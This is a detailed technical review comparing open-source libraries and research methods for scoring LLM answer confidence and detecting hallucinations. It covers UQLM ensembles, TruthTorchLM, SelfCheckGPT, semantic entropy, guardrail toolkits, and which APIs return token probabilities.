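CoCoA (short for "consistency and confidence") comes from a 2025 paper by Roman Vashurin and others, several of whom also work on LM-Polygraph. It multiplies the original response's length-normalised probability by the average similarity between that response and the samples. With a probability of 0.71 and a similarity of 0.8, the CoCoA score is 0.57. Multiplying is stricter than averaging when the samples mostly disagree with the response. With a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.3, the average is 0.63 but the CoCoA score is 0.29. Consistent errors still score high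 because both factors are high.

### Judges and their templates

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question and the proposed answer and rates whether the answer is correct. It sees no reference answer. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one, and `LLMPanel` accepts several at once. Each judge uses one of four templates:

| Template | Possible scores |
|---|---|
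| Binary | 0 (incorrect) or 1 (correct) |
| Ternary | 0, 0.5 (uncertain) or 1 |
| Continuous | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Likert | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 |

In their experiments, Bouchard and Chauhan asked the judge to rate its confidence in the whole answer from 0 to 100, then divided the rating by 100. In the prompt's two worked examples, the answer that Benjamin Franklin was the first US president gets a 4, and the answer that 2 + 2 = 4 gets a 99.

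The choice of template affects AUROC because a binary judge produces many ties. A binary judge that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.65, the average of 90% and the 40% of wrong answers it rejects. A continuous judge could do better by ranking the answers within the accepted group, if its finer ratings track correctness. A binary judge also gives the user no threshold to adjust.

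A panel returns each judge's score and several summaries, including the average, the median and the minimum. CVS Health's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a tutorial for the class, adds the maximum and majority voting. If three judges give 1, 0.75 and 0, the average is 0.58, the median 0.75 and the minimum 0. A hospital might use the minimum so that one low score sends an answer to a person for review, but a shopping assistant that did the same would block too many good answers.

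A model judging its own answer probably shares the misconception that produced it, which is the reason for using several models. Bouchard and Chauhan cite an experiment in which a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge and showed less bias of this kind. However, judges from different companies may still have learned the same common misconception.

### The ensemble

UQLM's ensemble score is a weighted average of other scores:

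score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

An ensemble's weights are never negative and add up to 1. Users can set them by hand, accept the defaults or let the library choose them using labelled answers. An ensemble has the cost and delay of all its component scorers, according to CVS Health's *Ensemble Scorers*.

The off-the-shelf version is BS Detector, which Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller proposed in 2023. It averages exact match rate and non-contradiction probability to get a consistency score, then averages that score with the model's own rating of its answer as correct (1), uncertain (0.5) or incorrect (0). BS Detector needs only text access and no labels, so it is the obvious first method to try on an API-only model.

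To tune an ensemble, the user supplies questions with reference answers. UQLM generates responses, grades them (by default the model itself compares them with the references) and computes all the component scores. The Optuna optimiser then searches for the weights that give the best result on these graded responses. CVS Health's *Generalized Ensemble* lists AUROC, F1-score and accuracy among the possible objectives. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the library can pick one afterwards, but for F1 it searches for the weights and threshold together.

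Tuning can reverse a ranking. Take the correct answer "KRAS G12C." and a wrong answer to some other question, a misconception that the model repeats word for word:

| Answer | Exact match | Non-contradiction | Self-judge | Equal weights | Weights 0, 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KRAS G12C." (correct) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Repeated misconception (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

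With equal weights, the wrong answer ranks higher. If the labelled set contains many cases like these, the optimiser will move weight from exact match to the judge, and the correct answer will rank higher. On a set where the judge is unreliable, it would move weight the other way, so weights tuned on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

The weighted average can ignore a component, but it also can't apply a conditional rule, such as relying on the judge only when all the samples agree. According to CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, the class accepts only some of the single-generation scorers as token-probability components, which excludes CoCoA and semantic density.

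### The companion paper's experiments

Bouchard and Chauhan first posted the companion paper in April 2025 and last revised it on 12 November 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted it. In the August 2025 revision, they tested five consistency scorers, two token-probability scorers, three judges and the tuned ensemble. Most of the individual scorers come from other groups, but Bouchard and Chauhan proposed the tuned ensemble themselves. Both work for CVS Health and hold stock in it.

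The UQLM experiments used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. NQ-Open and PopQA contain factual questions with free-text answers, GSM8K and SVAMP are maths word problems with numerical answers, and CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. A program can grade the answers in all six. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered every question once and then produced 15 samples per question at a temperature of 1. All of these models except Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google had retired by then, also served as judges.

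For the ensemble, Bouchard and Chauhan tuned the weights on four fifths of the questions and measured AUROC on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the test. The table gives the highest AUROC for each model and dataset, with the scorer that reached it:

| Model | NQ-Open | PopQA | GSM8K | SVAMP | CSQA | AI2-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.84, ensemble | 0.86, ensemble | 0.84, ensemble | 0.88, semantic entropy | 0.87, GPT-4o judge | 0.90, ensemble |
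| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.79, ensemble | 0.87, ensemble | 0.82, ensemble | 0.89, minimum token probability | 0.79, ensemble | 0.93, length-normalised probability |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76, ensemble | 0.72, cosine similarity | 0.84, ensemble | 0.88, ensemble | 0.84, ensemble | 0.91, ensemble |
| GPT-4o | 0.73, ensemble | 0.91, ensemble | 0.90, ensemble | 0.89, ensemble | 0.84, ensemble | 0.86, length-normalised probability |

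The ensemble beat all its parts in 18 of the 24 cases, a figure Bouchard and Chauhan repeat in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version. That is a good result, because winning meant beating the best of up to ten scorers, and a user without labels wouldn't know which one that was. But the count doesn't show how large the wins were, and the ensemble learned from about 800 graded answers in each case, while the individual scorers used none.

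Excluding the ensemble, a consistency scorer came first in 11 cases, a judge in 8 and a token-probability scorer in 5. This tally understates how well token probabilities performed. Only two token-probability scorers were tested, against five consistency scorers, and the two scored almost the same in most cases. Neither could run on GPT-3.5 because the researchers' access to that model didn't include token probabilities. Token-probability scorers therefore came first in 5 of the 18 cases where they could be used, without requiring any extra generations.

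The best consistency scorer in 18 of 24 cases was one of the two that use an NLI model (semantic entropy and non-contradiction probability). GPT-4o was the best judge in 19 of the 24. It was also the most accurate of the four models on every dataset, and Bouchard and Chauhan suggest choosing judges by how well they answer the same kind of question. This makes sense, but three judges are thin evidence for a general rule. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three, was barely better than chance at judging maths answers from any of the four models.

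On the multiple-choice tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash's samples matched its original response 99% of the time on CSQA and almost always on AI2-ARC. The consistency scorers therefore had almost no variation to measure, and filtering by them did not improve accuracy. Yet length-normalised probability reached 0.93 on AI2-ARC, the highest figure in the table. This is probably because token probabilities show differences in confidence that 15 samples often miss. If a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.99, all 15 samples will agree 86% of the time, which looks the same as a case where the probability is 0.9999. However, Tan and colleagues' results show that token probabilities don't reliably detect consistent errors.

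Bouchard and Chauhan also measured how accurate the models were on answers that scored at or above a threshold. Gemini 1.0 Pro got 15% of the PopQA questions right overall, but 69% of the answers that scored at least about 0.6 on the best consistency scorer were right. At the same threshold, filtering with the best token-probability scorer raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 55% to 81%. An unfiltered accuracy of 55% is low for GPT-4o on school maths, which suggests that it answered without working through the problems. Scorers may behave differently when the model reasons first.

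The F1-scores need more caution, because a high F1 on an easy dataset is very weak evidence that a scorer catches errors. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that get accepted). The ensemble had the best F1 in 16 of 24 cases, including 0.97 for Gemini 1.0 Pro on AI2-ARC, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1.00. But if a model is right 95% of the time, accepting every answer also gives an F1 of 0.97. On NQ-Open, the best F1 for the same model was 0.62, from exact match rate, the crudest scorer in the test.

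### Later evidence on ensembles

The companion paper left open how many labels an ensemble needs and whether a weighted average is the best way to combine scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), also from CVS Health, examines both questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its short-answer experiments use five datasets of 1,000 questions, ten samples per question and 17 scorers, including newer ones such as probability margin, semantic density and CoCoA. It compares the weighted average with logistic regression, random forest and gradient-boosted trees.

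The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best individual scorer in 18 of the 20 short-answer cases. The two tied at 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini on the SimpleQA factual questions, and the ensemble scored 0.01 lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the maths set BigMath. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they chose the best individual scorer using the test data, which makes it a stronger baseline than any a user could pick in advance. But the best ensemble was also chosen from four, which may explain part of its lead.

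The weighted average needs few labels. Its AUROC often levelled off after 100 to 200 graded answers, while logistic regression usually took 200 to 300. On some datasets it performed as well as any other method. On OpenR1-Math, a set of maths problems, it reached only about 0.80 to 0.86, while random forest reached 0.90 for both Gemini models. Chauhan and colleagues consider logistic regression the best compromise between accuracy and stability. `UQEnsemble` offers only the weighted average, so using another method requires exporting the component scores and training a classifier separately, which takes a few lines of code in any standard machine-learning package.

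Logistic regression or a random forest can also turn the scores into something closer to a probability. The best ensemble's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, never exceeded 0.06 in the study's 32 cases, which include long answers and code. Among answers with a score of 0.8, roughly 74% to 86% would therefore typically be right.

Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on labels from one dataset and tested them on another from the same domain, for example training on OpenR1-Math and testing on BigMath. The ensembles still beat the best individual scorer in 23 of 28 cases. This is an easier test than moving from trivia to maths, where LARS performed poorly, so the result supports reusing an ensemble when a company's questions change slightly, but not when the subject changes.

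Ensembles made only of sampling-based text scorers did nearly as well as the full set, while those made only of single-generation token scorers gained little. This is probably because the six token scorers summarize the same token probabilities and so largely repeat one another, whereas averaging helps most when scorers make different mistakes. A user without token probabilities therefore loses little accuracy but needs extra compute to generate the samples.

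### Coverage compared with TruthTorchLM

TruthTorchLM and UQLM share fewer methods than their descriptions suggest. Both have semantic entropy, P(True), length-normalised token probability and a count of semantic clusters. TruthTorchLM's verbalized confidence is also nearly the same as UQLM's continuous judge when the judge is the model that wrote the answer.

| Type of method | TruthTorchLM | UQLM |
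|---|---|---|
| Trained probe on hidden states | SAPLMA | None |
| Untrained scores from internal states | INSIDE, attention score | None |
| Learned or meaning-weighted token scores | LARS, MARS, SAR | None |
| Scores from candidate tokens at each position | None | Probability margin, top-K negentropy |
| Samples weighted by token probability | Semantic entropy, SAR | Semantic entropy, semantic density, CoCoA |
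| Graph scores for short answers | Eccentricity, matrix degree, kernel language entropy and others | None |
| Rephrased or follow-up questions | Self-detection, cross-examination | None |
| Web search or supplied documents | Google search check, MiniCheck | None |
| Panel of judges with selectable templates | None | `LLMPanel` |
| Tunable ensemble | None | `UQEnsemble` |

Bouchard and colleagues deliberately left out web searches, arguing that they add delay and can bring in false information. Google search check's weak result on trivia in Yaldiz and colleagues' evaluation gives that view some support. Still, without outside evidence, UQLM can't catch a falsehood that the model states with high confidence and all the judges rate as true. TruthTorchLM's multi-LLM collaboration also consults other models, but it doesn't let the user choose a rating scale or combine several verdicts.

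TruthTorchLM's SAPLMA and LARS are trained on labelled answers to recognise wrong ones, while UQLM keeps its scorers fixed and uses labels only to fit their weights. UQLM's approach has far fewer parameters to fit, which is probably why 100 to 200 labels can be enough, while Bakman and colleagues trained SAPLMA and LARS on many thousands. A user could combine the two by adding a LARS score to a UQLM ensemble, but would have to write the code that connects the libraries.

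The published results don't show which approach detects more errors. Yaldiz and colleagues did not test UQLM's ensemble, and Bouchard and Chauhan did not test LARS or SAPLMA. Both groups used GSM8K, where LARS scored 0.840 on answers from GPT-4o-mini and the UQLM ensemble scored 0.90 on answers from GPT-4o. Because the answers came from different models, and GPT-4o got nearly half of the questions wrong, the 0.06 difference could come from the answers rather than the detectors.

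## Narrower open-source packages

Several smaller open-source packages offer one or a few methods rather than dozens, which may be enough for some users. SelfCheckGPT, PolygraphLLM and the research code for semantic entropy compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model. NeMo Guardrails and LangKit are toolkits for running and monitoring chatbots that include a consistency check among many other features. Guardrails AI and OpenAI Guardrails compare an answer with documents, which is also called "hallucination detection" but doesn't measure the model's uncertainty.

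| Package | Compares the answer with | Access needed | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Other samples | Text only | The user supplies them |
| Semantic entropy research code | Other samples | Token probabilities | The package generates them |
| PolygraphLLM | Other samples | Text only for some methods | The user supplies them |
| NeMo Guardrails | Other samples or documents | Text only | The package generates them |
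| LangKit | Other responses | Text only | The user logs prompts and responses |
| Guardrails AI | Documents | Text only | Either |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Documents | Text only | The package generates them |

### SelfCheckGPT and its five variants

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul maintains, scores a passage sentence by sentence. The user splits the passage into sentences and supplies several more passages that the same model wrote for the same prompt. The package doesn't generate text itself, which Bouchard and colleagues consider a barrier for people outside AI research, but this means it can check stored text from any model. Unlike a high confidence score, a high SelfCheckGPT score means a likely hallucination.

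The five variants differ in how they compare a sentence with the samples. Context7's *SelfCheckGPT*, a documentation page generated automatically from the repository, applies all five to the same short passage. The passage says that Michael Alan Weiner, born on 31 March 1942, is an American radio host who hosts The Savage Nation. One of the three samples repeats the birth date and nationality but calls the show The Savage Country. Another describes a Canadian born in January 1960 who works at The New York Times. The last repeats the original birth date and nationality, adds a PhD from MIT and mentions no show.

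| Variant | Sentence on birth and job | Sentence on the show |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Question answering | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| n-gram (single words, rarest word) | 3.48 | 4.57 |
| NLI | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Prompting | 0.33 | 0.67 |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, using a language model's internal representation of each word. For each sample, the variant finds the sentence most similar to the one being checked and subtracts the similarity from 1. The sentence on Weiner's birth and job gets only 0.07, although one of the three samples contradicts it on date and nationality. The contradicting sentence has nearly the same wording, and BERTScore mostly reflects wording. BERTScore is therefore a risky choice for answers that depend on a name or a number.

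The NLI variant averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. Its score of 0.33 for the same sentence is consistent with one of three samples contradicting it. The prompting variant asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence and averages the answers, counting "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The model can run locally or through an API from OpenAI or Groq.

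The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about each sentence. It answers them from the original passage and again from the samples, then scores how much the answers differ. This focuses the comparison on facts instead of wording, but it requires several helper models.

The n-gram variant only counts words or short runs of words. With single words, a word's score is −ln(count / total), where both numbers come from the passage and the samples together. The four texts in the Weiner example contain 97 tokens, including punctuation marks. "Nation" appears once, so it scores −ln(1/97), or 4.57. The rarest words in the sentence on birth and job, such as "American", each appear three times and score 3.48. This method takes very little compute, but it counts a synonym as a new word, and its scores have no upper limit. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, reduces the synonym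 problem by adding the probabilities of words with very similar meanings.

Every variant gives the higher score to the sentence about the show, even though Weiner, better known as Michael Savage, did host The Savage Nation. The NLI variant's average of 0.975 over three samples means that each sample scored at least 0.92, including the one that doesn't mention any show. This variant can therefore treat missing information as a contradiction, which is a problem because two accurate biographies rarely contain all the same facts.

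According to Context7, prompting with GPT-3.5-turbo is the most accurate variant on the project's own benchmark, and NLI offers the best balance of accuracy and speed. The benchmark contains 238 passages about people that GPT-3 wrote and annotators labelled sentence by sentence. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

Manakul added the BERTScore and question-answering variants in version 0.1.1, n-grams in 0.1.3, NLI in 0.1.4 and prompting in 0.1.6, according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog. PyPI dates the last release to 10 March 2024, and pepy.tech's *selfcheckgpt* page lists no version after 0.1.7. Development seems to have stopped, though pepy.tech still counts 628 downloads in a month. The package suits someone who already has several versions of a passage and wants to know which sentences to check.

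### The research code for semantic entropy

Jannik Kossen's repository, `semantic_uncertainty`, contains the code for Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Its three scripts run in order. The first generates answers and saves their token probabilities and hidden states, the second computes the uncertainty measures, and the third calculates summary metrics such as AUROC. The commands take one of twelve open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and one of five question datasets. Users would have to adapt the scripts to score their own questions.

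Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. They restricted each token to the 50 most likely candidates and also to the smallest group of candidates with a combined probability of 0.9. They graded a separate answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1. For sentence-length answers, the repository's settings use GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer entails another and GPT-4 to grade the answers. They also considered DeBERTa-large, a much smaller NLI model, but chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

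Reproducing these results therefore requires a paid OpenAI account and roughly $5 to $30 in OpenAI fees per run, even though the models under test are open-weight. It also depends on OpenAI keeping two old models available. The hardware can cost far more. SourcePulse's *semantic_uncertainty*, a third-party summary of the repository, lists one GPU with 24 GB of memory for 7-billion-parameter models and two 80 GB GPUs for 70-billion-parameter models. A demonstration run with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on TriviaQA takes about an hour on a data-centre GPU.

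An older repository by Lorenz Kuhn accompanied the group's 2023 paper on semantic entropy and is now deprecated. Farquhar and colleagues explain in their blog post that bugs in how the old code handled tokenizers made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. They also changed how they estimate entropy. A semantic entropy score from the 2023 paper, or from a project that copied its code, is therefore a poor baseline for a newer method.

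SourcePulse lists Kossen's repository as inactive, with the last commit made a year before SourcePulse's summary. The code is still useful for reproducing the published experiments or checking another library's semantic entropy against the original. TruthTorchLM or UQLM would take less work to use in a new application.

### Cisco's PolygraphLLM

Cisco Research describes PolygraphLLM as a Python package with a visual dashboard and several detection methods, including semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE). It is separate from LM-Polygraph, despite the similar name. Dang Nguyen and Baharan Mirzasoleiman of UCLA and Ali Payani of Cisco proposed SNNE as a generalisation of semantic entropy. SNNE uses the similarity between every pair of answers, whereas semantic entropy sorts the answers into clusters.

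The difference matters most for longer answers. Suppose five samples agree on the main point but each adds a different detail. No sample fully entails another, so semantic entropy puts them in five clusters and gives the maximum value, ln 5 (about 1.61), just as it would for five answers with nothing in common. Pairwise similarity can distinguish the two cases. Kernel language entropy, which TruthTorchLM includes, has a similar purpose.

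PolygraphLLM's basic example passes in a prompt along with answers that the user has already generated. A weighted version of SNNE also needs token probabilities.

### Consistency checks in chatbot toolkits

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's library for adding rules, called rails, to a chatbot. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the library's hallucination check, a simplified form of SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant. The library generates two extra responses by default, then asks a language model whether the original response agrees with them. If the answer is no, the chatbot either says it doesn't know or adds a warning to its response. NVIDIA's tool for evaluating this check generates the extra responses at a temperature of 1.

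The check returns yes or no, so a developer can't rank answers by confidence or adjust a threshold. It also uses only two extra responses, so it can easily miss disagreement. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in 70% of runs, both extra responses will repeat it about half the time, and the chatbot will show the answer without a warning. Each checked message needs at least three more model calls, but developers have to turn the check on for particular kinds of message, such as questions about people, which limits the total. The check is reasonable for a team that already uses NeMo Guardrails, but it is a weak reason to adopt the library.

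LangKit, from the monitoring company WhyLabs, calculates statistics about the prompts and responses that pass through an application. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists readability, sentiment, toxicity, similarity to known attacks and consistency between responses. According to a GitHub issue, the consistency check combines semantic similarity with a language model's judgement. These statistics are better suited to tracking whether a chatbot's answers have become less consistent over time than to deciding whether to show a particular answer.

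It is unclear whether anyone still maintains LangKit. Ecosyste.ms recorded new code on 29 October 2024, but it last updated its record that day, so it would not show any later work. In January 2025, WhyLabs released its commercial platform as open source and said that existing customers could use the hosted version until 9 March. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails includes instructions for recent reasoning models, which suggests that work on that package continues.

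### Checking an answer against a document

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The developer wants to know whether the answer follows from those documents. Guardrails AI defines hallucination in these terms, as text that the input does not support.

Guardrails AI provides its checks as separate components called validators. One divides the source text into chunks, finds those closest in meaning to each part of the answer, and uses a language model to check whether they support it. Guardrails AI rules out using this validator for general question answering without a source. Other validators use an NLI model or only a similarity threshold. In one of the company's examples, "The capital of France is London" fails against a reference that names Paris. A validator from February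 2024 retrieves its own evidence from Wikipedia, for users who have a topic but no source text.

OpenAI Guardrails offers a similar check, which compares claims with documents the user has uploaded. According to *Hallucination Detection*, vLLM Semantic Router uses small trained classifiers to mark the unsupported words in an answer. NeMo Guardrails also has a document check, separate from its consistency check, that blocks any answer scoring below 0.5. NVIDIA warns that a reasoning model used as the judge may reach its token limit, 1,024 by default, before it produces a score. The library then returns 0 and blocks the answer, even if the answer was correct.

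Bouchard and colleagues place Ragas and DeepEval, two toolkits for evaluating language model applications, in the same category. They object that such tools can approve an answer that merely copies the wording of the prompt. Bouchard and colleagues develop a competing library, but their objection is sound for checks based on similarity. "Returns within 90 days" closely resembles "returns within 30 days", as did the two birth dates in the Weiner example. A good NLI model or judge should handle that case better.

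A document check and a consistency check can disagree even when both work perfectly. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how many days they have to return a jacket:

| Shop's document | Chatbot's answer | Samples | Correct answer | Document check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | Half say 14 days | 30 days | Passes | Flags |
| 30 days | 14 days | All say 14 days | 30 days | Flags | Passes |
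| 30 days, out of date | 30 days | All say 30 days | 14 days | Passes | Passes |
| Does not cover returns | 30 days | All say 30 days | 30 days | Flags | Passes |

The document check compares an answer with what the shop wrote, and the consistency check compares it with the model's other answers. Only the document check can catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as the 14 days in the second row. If the document is out of date, a model that follows it will pass both checks and still mislead the customer. The shop can fix this by updating the document, but not by sampling more answers.

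## What runs on API-only models and what needs open weights

TruthTorchLM and UQLM can only use the data they receive from the model. Their methods draw on four kinds of data: the text of the answer, the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, the probabilities of the leading alternatives at each position, and the model's internal states. The text is nearly always available, but access to the other three depends on the provider, the software between the provider and the toolkit, and sometimes a setting in the request.

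### The connections

When TruthTorchLM loads a model through the Hugging Face library, the model runs in the user's own Python process, so TruthTorchLM can read every number the model computes. The opening example by Yaldiz and colleagues loads Llama-3-8B-Instruct onto a graphics card in 16-bit precision, where the weights alone take about 16 GB of memory. When a model is called by name through LiteLLM, TruthTorchLM gets only what the provider includes in its reply.

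UQLM always connects through a LangChain chat model. Users can run an open-weight model locally in a program such as Ollama, which answers requests much as a remote API would. Ollama doesn't expose hidden activations, but none of UQLM's scorers use them. In TruthTorchLM, however, SAPLMA, INSIDE and the attention score are unavailable if users serve a model locally and call it by name through LiteLLM.

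Token probabilities are usually returned as logarithms, called logprobs, so a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69. They are harder to pass on than text because each provider has its own way of requesting and returning them. Even within OpenAI, the older Chat Completions interface takes a `logprobs` parameter, while the newer Responses interface takes an entry in a list called `include`. Bouchard and colleagues refer users to LangChain's instructions for requesting logprobs and checking that a given connector returns them.

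### What each method reads

| Methods | Library | Text | Chosen-token probabilities | Top-K alternatives | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity, matrix degree, kernel language entropy, directional entailment graph | TruthTorchLM | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consistency scorers, including count-based semantic entropy | UQLM | Yes | No | No | No |
| Verbalized confidence, self-detection, cross-examination, multi-LLM collaboration | TruthTorchLM | Yes | No | No | No |
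| LLM judges | UQLM | Yes | No | No | No |
| MiniCheck, Google search check | TruthTorchLM | Yes | No | No | No |
| LARS, MARS, SAR | TruthTorchLM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Probability-based semantic entropy | Both | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Semantic density, CoCoA | UQLM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sequence probability, minimum token probability | UQLM | No | Yes | No | No |
| P(True) | Both | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
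| Probability margin, top-K negentropy | UQLM | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAPLMA, INSIDE, attention score | TruthTorchLM | Yes | No | No | Yes |

P(True) may need the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose, because it uses the probability of "true" even when the model answers "false".

UQLM's count-based version of semantic entropy works with a text-only API, although Yaldiz and colleagues class semantic entropy as a method that needs token probabilities. This was UQLM's only version until July 2025, when the developers added a probability-based one in release 0.2.0, according to CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026).

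Even with an API-only model, most consistency methods run an NLI model on the user's machine, and LARS runs its own small scoring model there. CVS Health added a length limit to UQLM's token-probability class in version 0.4.4 because some users' graphics cards could run out of memory. A laptop can handle a few short answers, but scoring thousands requires a graphics card.

### Token probabilities in late 2026

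OpenAI's strongest models don't return token probabilities (logprobs). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove logprobs and the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the previous generation, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it replies) to "none", which two of the models don't allow. *Using GPT-5.4* has the same rule for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and requests that break it fail with an error.

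| OpenAI model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | No |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | They don't reason first | Yes |

The last two rows will soon be out of date, because OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 models on 11 December 2026 and both GPT-4o models on 14 January 2027. Parts of the published evaluations of TruthTorchLM and UQLM used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and nobody will be able to repeat them through the standard API after the January shutdown. Several of TruthTorchLM's code examples also use GPT-4o mini, including as the grader for calibration, and will need a different model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna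 as the replacement, which can return token probabilities only if the user turns its reasoning off.

The user therefore has to choose between an answer the model has reasoned about and an answer with probabilities attached. Even if probabilities were available after reasoning, they would be less informative. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to KRAS G12C in 80% of runs and to KRAS G12D in the other 20%, and the model then writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99 each time. The token score is 0.99 for both answers because the uncertainty was settled during the reasoning, before the answer began. Repeatedly sampling both the reasoning and the answer would reveal the disagreement. Someone running an open-weight reasoning model, where the probabilities are always available, should therefore be wary of scores that use only the final answer's tokens.

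Access to token probabilities at other providers has varied by model and interface. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Python library reports an error that Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't support logprobs. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, another developer found that Google's OpenAI-style interface rejected the logprobs field as unknown. Yet Bouchard and Chauhan obtained token probabilities from Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash for their experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations older than Gemini 4, so the complaints are poor evidence about what Google offers now.

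Open weights don't help much if another company runs the model. In *Add support for logprobs in model API response*, Verdi asked Groq, which hosts open-weight models, to provide logprobs because OpenAI's API did and Groq's didn't. Groq may have added them since. The only dependable way to check is to send the intended model a test request with the reasoning effort and output format the finished application will use.

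### An API that returns only text

With GPT-6.2 Astra, users can run UQLM's consistency scorers, judges and default ensemble, BS Detector, all of which need only text. They can also run TruthTorchLM's graph scores, questioning methods and document checks. In TruthTorchLM's capital-of-France example, self-detection would still work, but LARS and plain token confidence would lack the token probabilities they need.

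Sampling is less straightforward than the table suggests, because GPT-6.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting. Users have to rely on OpenAI's built-in randomness and can't match the temperature used in a published experiment. They also need to check that neither the library nor the connector adds a temperature to the request.

Length limits can also cause problems with reasoning models, because the hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. TruthTorchLM's examples for local models cap the output at 64 or 100 tokens, which is plenty for a trivia answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model can reach its limit before it writes any visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. A user who copied the cap from TruthTorchLM's examples could pay for five empty samples. If the library then compared them as ordinary answers, they would all match.

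### An API that returns token probabilities

Some API-only models return token probabilities, such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. With these models, TruthTorchLM users can also use LARS, MARS, SAR, P(True) and semantic entropy. UQLM users can also use the token-probability scorers and include more scorers in an ensemble. CVS Health added support for probability margin, semantic density, CoCoA and P(True) to `UQEnsemble` in version 0.5.4, released in January 2026, although the ensemble tutorial lists fewer scorers.

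An API that returns the probability of each chosen token may not return the probabilities of the alternatives. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with several combinations of settings. All four returned the chosen token's probability when the request was set up correctly. When the developer requested two or more candidates per position, GPT-5.1 returned up to five, but the other three failed with a server error. At that point a UQLM user could have computed length-normalised probability on GPT-5.4 but not probability margin, which needs the top two candidates. Another developer later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4 lists logprobs as supported with reasoning off and doesn't mention a limit on candidates.

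P(True) suits this kind of API well because it needs the probability of only one word, which makes it less sensitive to the answer's wording than the other token scores.

### An open-weight model on the user's own machine

TruthTorchLM can run all of its methods in the table on a Hugging Face model. The user also controls the temperature and can keep the same weights for years, so a provider retiring the model won't invalidate a calibrated threshold.

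Of the methods that use a model's internal states, SAPLMA needs labelled answers for training. The two that don't, INSIDE and the attention score, both did worse than semantic entropy in Yaldiz and colleagues' evaluation. A user without labelled answers therefore gains mainly reliable token probabilities from running the model locally.

Even when UQLM gets token probabilities from a local model, their meaning can depend on the program that serves the model. The current version of vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models, computes logprobs before applying the temperature, according to the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*. The reported values therefore describe the model's original distribution rather than the temperature-adjusted one it sampled from.

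### When probabilities go missing

A normal-looking reply without probabilities is more dangerous than an error message, because the user may not notice that anything is wrong. In the forum test, all four models returned a success code but no logprobs when the developer set the number of candidates and left out the `include` entry. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted logprobs as confidence scores for classification labels. The user received them at first, but the list came back empty after they turned on structured outputs, a setting that makes the reply follow a fixed data format. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a developer received logprobs for some input texts but not for others.

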